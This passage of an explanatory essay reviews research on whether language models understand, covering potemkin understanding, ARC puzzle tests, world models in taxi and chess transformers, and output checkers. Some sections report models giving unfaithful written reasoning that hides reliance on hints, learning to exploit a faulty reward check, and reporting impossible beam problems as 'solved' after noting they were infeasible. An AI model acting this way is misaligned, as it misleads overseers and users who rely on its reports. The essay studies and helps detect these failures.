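- **Principled understanding:** a compact circuit replaces memorised cases. For example, one small transformer learned to add on a clock face with 113 numbers. It first memorised its training examples, but after about 10,000 passes through them its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. By then it was converting the numbers into angles and adding those.

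The two views disagree about a machine, described by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981, that looks up every reply in an enormous table. If the table were complete, the machine would pass any behavioural test, but on the mechanistic view it would understand nothing. Sceptics such as Bender and Koller hold that language models only reproduce statistical patterns in text. One way to test this is to use material that no model can have memorised. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports tests with invented grammar rules, in which models had to use the ending "-qw". They often attached it to the wrong words, as in "schoolqw", but many of their errors followed a pattern, which suggests they had partly learned the rule.

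Beckmann and Queloz think the sceptical picture is no longer tenable, but they also find that good and bad mechanisms run side by side in the same model. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 combines an estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the final digits. Some models have a circuit that follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to its content can override it. These models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd, such as "all apples are vegetations". Finding a good circuit therefore shows what a model can do, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do it on the next question. Even the certified circuit claims described earlier hold only for the kinds of prompts the researchers sampled.

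### Stating a rule and applying it

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few ways. Suppose the only mistake anyone makes in the comparison task is to report the smaller number instead of the larger. One question, such as (3, 2), is then enough to test whether a person understands the task. Network B, which computes x1 − 2, also answers this question correctly, but it makes a mistake that people don't. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "keystone" for a minimal set of questions that is enough to test whether a person understands. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers the keystone correctly but its f differs from f* on some other input.

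"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models had to define each concept, because a correct definition would suggest that a person understood it. They also had to say whether given examples fitted the concept, produce new examples under set conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then acknowledged that it didn't.

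The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows the share of wrong answers on concepts that a model had defined correctly.

| Task | Average | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 27.5% | 23.5% | 33% |
| Producing examples | 40% | 23% | 62% |
| Editing examples | 40% | 29% | 52% |

(The published classification rates are twice as high, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that guessing scores 100%.)

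*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study has no human baseline. This gap is serious because potemkin understanding is defined as a pattern of answers that no person would give. The study did not test people who can define a sonnet or a Nash equilibrium, so nobody knows how many of them would fail the other tasks. The critique also halves all three sets of error rates to undo the study's scaling, but the study had doubled only the classification rates, so the critique's figures for the other two sets are too low.

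A second experiment depends less on assumptions about people. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a new conversation whether that text fitted the concept. GPT-4o's answers contradicted each other in 32% of cases, compared with 1.5% for o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering. As in the swap check on Network B, a contradiction means that at least one answer is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, since a model can make the same mistake twice.

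### Results from 2026

These models are now old, but newer ones show similar gaps. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, adapted the test to ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. (ARC here stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and has nothing to do with the Alignment Research Center.) Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The usual test is to apply the rule to one new grid. Beger and colleagues added five other tasks, each in a new conversation:

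- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule
- produce a new pair that follows it
- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 87.6% of the 400 public training puzzles in the usual format but passed all five other tasks on only 37.6%. Kimi K2.5 solved 63.4% in the usual format and passed all five other tasks on 38.6%. On 50 new puzzles, none of the five models tested passed all five tasks more than 8% of the time.

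Much of this drop is arithmetic, since a model that passes each of five independent tasks 85% of the time passes all five only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues tested whether varied tasks reveal more failures than repetition does, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every task. Trying each of the five tasks once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for trying one task five times. Without the task of producing a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%, so most of the failures look like ordinary unreliability.

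Beger and colleagues also report that when a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer elsewhere, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time. They take this as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. But a low figure is almost guaranteed, because a fully correct program must disagree with every wrong answer. A more informative figure would be how often a model with a correct program gets the other tasks wrong.

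The gap between stating knowledge and applying it also varies between benchmarks. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares questions about what a character in a story knows with questions that require using this knowledge, such as predicting what the character will do. On SimpleToM, a Llama model answered 99.4% of the first kind correctly but only 27.5% of the second. On OpenToM, no model had a gap of more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third benchmark, one model was better at applying the knowledge than at stating it. A large gap on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is generally unable to apply what it can state.

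*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on engineering problems about beams, some of which were physically impossible. In one experiment, the model accepted 15 of 20 impossible beams. In 13 of those 15 answers, it stated that the design was not feasible but still reported the problem as "solved". On a new set of beams, it rejected between 14 and 18 of every 20 impossible designs. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) reports that when models received a warning, they solved the sound version of a problem and rejected the impossible one in 39 of 45 cases. An engineer who relied only on the reported status would miss a fault the model had already found, so it makes sense to check the status against the calculation.

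### The set-up as part of what is tested

A score also depends on how the testers run the model and which inputs they choose. Beger and colleagues set all five models to low reasoning effort to save computation, but on the new puzzles Claude Opus 4.6 used far more tokens than the others. It also had the best results on five of the six measures, and the extra computation may explain some of that lead.

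The choice of inputs had a larger effect. When Beger and colleagues ran the models' programs for the public puzzles on a broader set of grids, only about 3% passed. In one puzzle, for example, every grid in the demonstrations is three cells wide, but the broader set includes other widths. A solver would have little reason to infer the broader rule from such demonstrations, so the 3% pass rate is weak evidence of how well the models understood them. Anyone planning to use a model should therefore test it with the settings and kinds of input it will have in use.

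Claims that models cannot generalise can also go out of date. The best models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for several years, but recent reasoning models do so well in its usual format that its makers have released two successors, ARC-AGI-2 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3.

### Whether a model has learned the map

A model can apply individual rules well without an accurate picture of how a domain fits together. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, studied domains with a known set of states and fixed rules for moving between them. In a city, the state is the current intersection together with the destination. A model has recovered the structure if, after any sequence of moves s that leads to a state q, it allows exactly the continuations that are possible from q:

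for every state q and every sequence s leading to q: L_model(s) = L_true(q)

Here L is the set of allowed continuations.

The usual test is whether the model's next move is legal, and it can be very misleading. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of states, because columns are rarely full. Only a sequence long enough to fill a column reveals the difference between two boards. They therefore use two tests that look further ahead:

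- **Compression:** take two sequences that lead to the same state, and check whether the model allows the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** take two sequences that lead to different states, and check whether the model separates the continuations that are possible from only one of them. Precision is the share of the model's separations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true ones that it finds.

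Three transformers were trained on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes under varying traffic, and a third from random walks. A probe, which is a simple classifier, was also trained to read the current intersection from the model's internal state.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Probe accuracy | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
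|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with varying traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first model found the true shortest route in 97% of new journeys, but it treated two routes to the same place alike only 10% of the time. The low score may partly reflect a learned bias towards short routes rather than a failure to learn which routes are legal. The test counts a continuation as allowed only if the model gives each step a probability above 1%, and a model trained on shortest routes can be expected to give legal detours less than that.

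Forced detours are a fairer test, and the model did badly on them too. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 66%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk model did much better, with 97% of its journeys still valid when half its turns were replaced by random legal ones.

They also drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk model's directions. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and nonexistent flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just occasional mistakes in using an accurate map.

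Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but its compression score was only 0.21. These scores are now mainly of historical interest.

### Searching for an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, use chess to look for failures directly. They call a model sound if its next move is legal after every legal sequence of moves. Checking soundness fits the form of a verification query, where P is "the sequence so far is legal" and Q is "the model's next move is illegal". Their method is a search, so it can refute soundness but not prove it.

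Researchers trained 24 small models on six collections of games, using four training methods. On ordinary test games, the models with the most data made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. An attacker then played against each model, always choosing the legal move that led the model to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. None of the models was sound. The attacker forced an illegal move in about 97% of games against the model trained in the standard way on 10 million random games, but in only about 39% against the one trained on 16 million human games.

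The second model's better result came from games that all began with ten moves from its own training data. When games began with 60 random legal moves instead, the attacker's success rate rose to 86%. The model's knowledge of the rules was less reliable outside the kind of games that people play. Many models also failed suddenly once a game went past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. How a knight moves does not depend on the length of the game, so these models had learned a limit that is not part of the rules.

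A probe can give a false impression of soundness. Researchers found that Othello-GPT, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, stores the state of the board. When they changed the stored position of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board, which is strong evidence that it used the stored board. In Balogh and Jelasity's chess models, however, an accurate record of the board was available, but the moves did not follow from it. The directions that would improve the probe's reading were almost unrelated to those that would improve the next move. For the standard model trained on human games, about 81% of the illegal moves forced by an attack on the probe were also illegal on the board that the probe read.

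Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards their probes decode have little causal influence on the moves. But the probes read only the last layer, and earlier layers may use a record of the board. Changing that record in the earlier layers, as in the Othello experiments, would be a better test.

### Written reasoning as evidence of grounds

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the answer depends on this text, a reader can learn the model's reasons without a probe. But a model can also take its answer from a hint and then write a plausible derivation for it. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for this by measuring when the model settles on its answer.

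Zhang and colleagues created shortcuts in mathematics and programming tasks in three ways. Some prompts gave the correct answer as the opinion of "a Stanford professor". Other training questions contained the correct answer in an inconspicuous place, such as the question number. In the third version, the training program also rewarded wrong answers that had an irrelevant feature, such as being divisible by 5. For the first two, they counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right with the hint and wrong without it. For the third, the answer had to pass the faulty check and fail the correct one.

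The detection method works like this:

1. Cut the written reasoning off after each step.
2. Insert a marker that makes the model answer immediately.
3. Measure how strongly the probabilities for the first piece of the answer concentrate on a few options.
4. Combine these measurements into one score, which is high if the model was already committed early on.

Confidence in shortcut responses tended to be high from the start, while confidence in faithful ones grew as the reasoning progressed. Across three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, a random shortcut response scored higher than a random faithful one 78% to 95% of the time in mathematics and 64% to 77% of the time in programming. When one of the models was asked whether its answers would pass the check, its replies identified shortcuts in mathematics less well than guessing.

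GPT-4o, which read only the written reasoning, was poor at detecting shortcuts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of shortcuts caught with the share of flags that were correct, never exceeded 0.66. Flagging every response would score 0.67 if half of them used shortcuts.

A model may commit to an answer early because it has learned the answer, rather than because it is taking a shortcut. For example, it can commit to 56 as the product of 7 and 8 before writing anything. Zhang and colleagues selected difficult mathematics questions, so a threshold chosen on their data might raise many false alarms on easy ones. Some of their labels may also be wrong by chance. A model that ignores the hint and solves a question half the time will be right with the hint and wrong without it in a quarter of cases. Running the model several times with and without the hint and comparing the success rates would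 give better labels.

Training may make a language model's written reasoning less informative. Training often relies on a reward model, a network that scores responses roughly as a person would. Zhang and colleagues gave two reward models a mixture of faithful and shortcut responses. Among the responses the reward models accepted, the share with correct answers exceeded the share with faithful reasoning by 9.4 percentage points in mathematics and about 7 in programming. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on such scores could encourage more shortcuts.

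An auditor who wants to use a model's written reasoning as evidence should therefore find out whether training rewarded or penalised that reasoning. A mention of a shortcut is good evidence that the model used it, but the lack of a mention is much weaker evidence that it didn't. Experiments that remove a suspected hint can test whether the model relied on it in either case, but only for hints that someone thought to look for.

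### Checking each answer instead of the model

For some uses, nobody needs to know whether the model understands, because a separate program can check each answer. For example, the proof checker Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so an accepted proof can be trusted even if the model's previous 99 attempts failed. Lean could therefore confirm the counterexample to the Alignment Research Center's conjecture without anyone examining the OpenAI model that found it.

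People still have to check the statement being proved. Lean would accept a correct proof that Network B reports whether x1 exceeds 2, and someone who misread the theorem might think it held for every value of x2. A specification for a proof is often much easier to write than one for a photograph, but an error in it is just as serious.

Checkers also exist for tasks that models do unreliably. A chess program can reject illegal moves, and a route planner can compare directions with a real map. Rejecting illegal moves removes the errors that the attacks on the chess models exposed, but the remaining moves may still be bad. A short force calculation would catch a false report of "solved" for the impossible beams. Each guarantee comes from the checker and covers only the property it tests.

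A checker's value depends on how many errors it misses. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time and the checker accepts every correct answer. If the checker misses 1% of the wrong answers, about 0.25% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it misses half of them, about 11% are wrong. Software tests fall somewhere in this range, since they run a program only on selected inputs and may omit one on which it fails.

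A faulty checker does more harm if it is also used to train the model. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, models learned to exploit a rule that accepted wrong answers divisible by 5. A count of the errors a checker misses before training may therefore underestimate how many it misses in the trained model's answers.

Many tasks have no independent checker. A perfect checker for recognising dogs in photographs would itself be a perfect classifier, as in the regress objection. No program can confirm a medical forecast on the day a doctor needs it, or determine whether a summary has left out what matters to a particular reader.

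People often use a second language model as the judge in such cases, but then they also need to check whether the judge understands. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives examples from logic, where the correct verdict is known. GPT-5 correctly objected to several proofs that skipped a step involving a double negation, but accepted a structurally identical mistake in another proof. A judge like this can still be useful if someone measures its miss rate on labelled answers, for instance with the certificates over prompts described earlier.

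Timing limits output checks too. A mathematician can wait hours for a proof checker, and a programmer can run tests before releasing code. But an emergency brake has to act within a fraction of a second, so any check on the camera network's answer must finish in that time. If no checker is both fast and accurate enough, the evidence has to come from testing the network beforehand.
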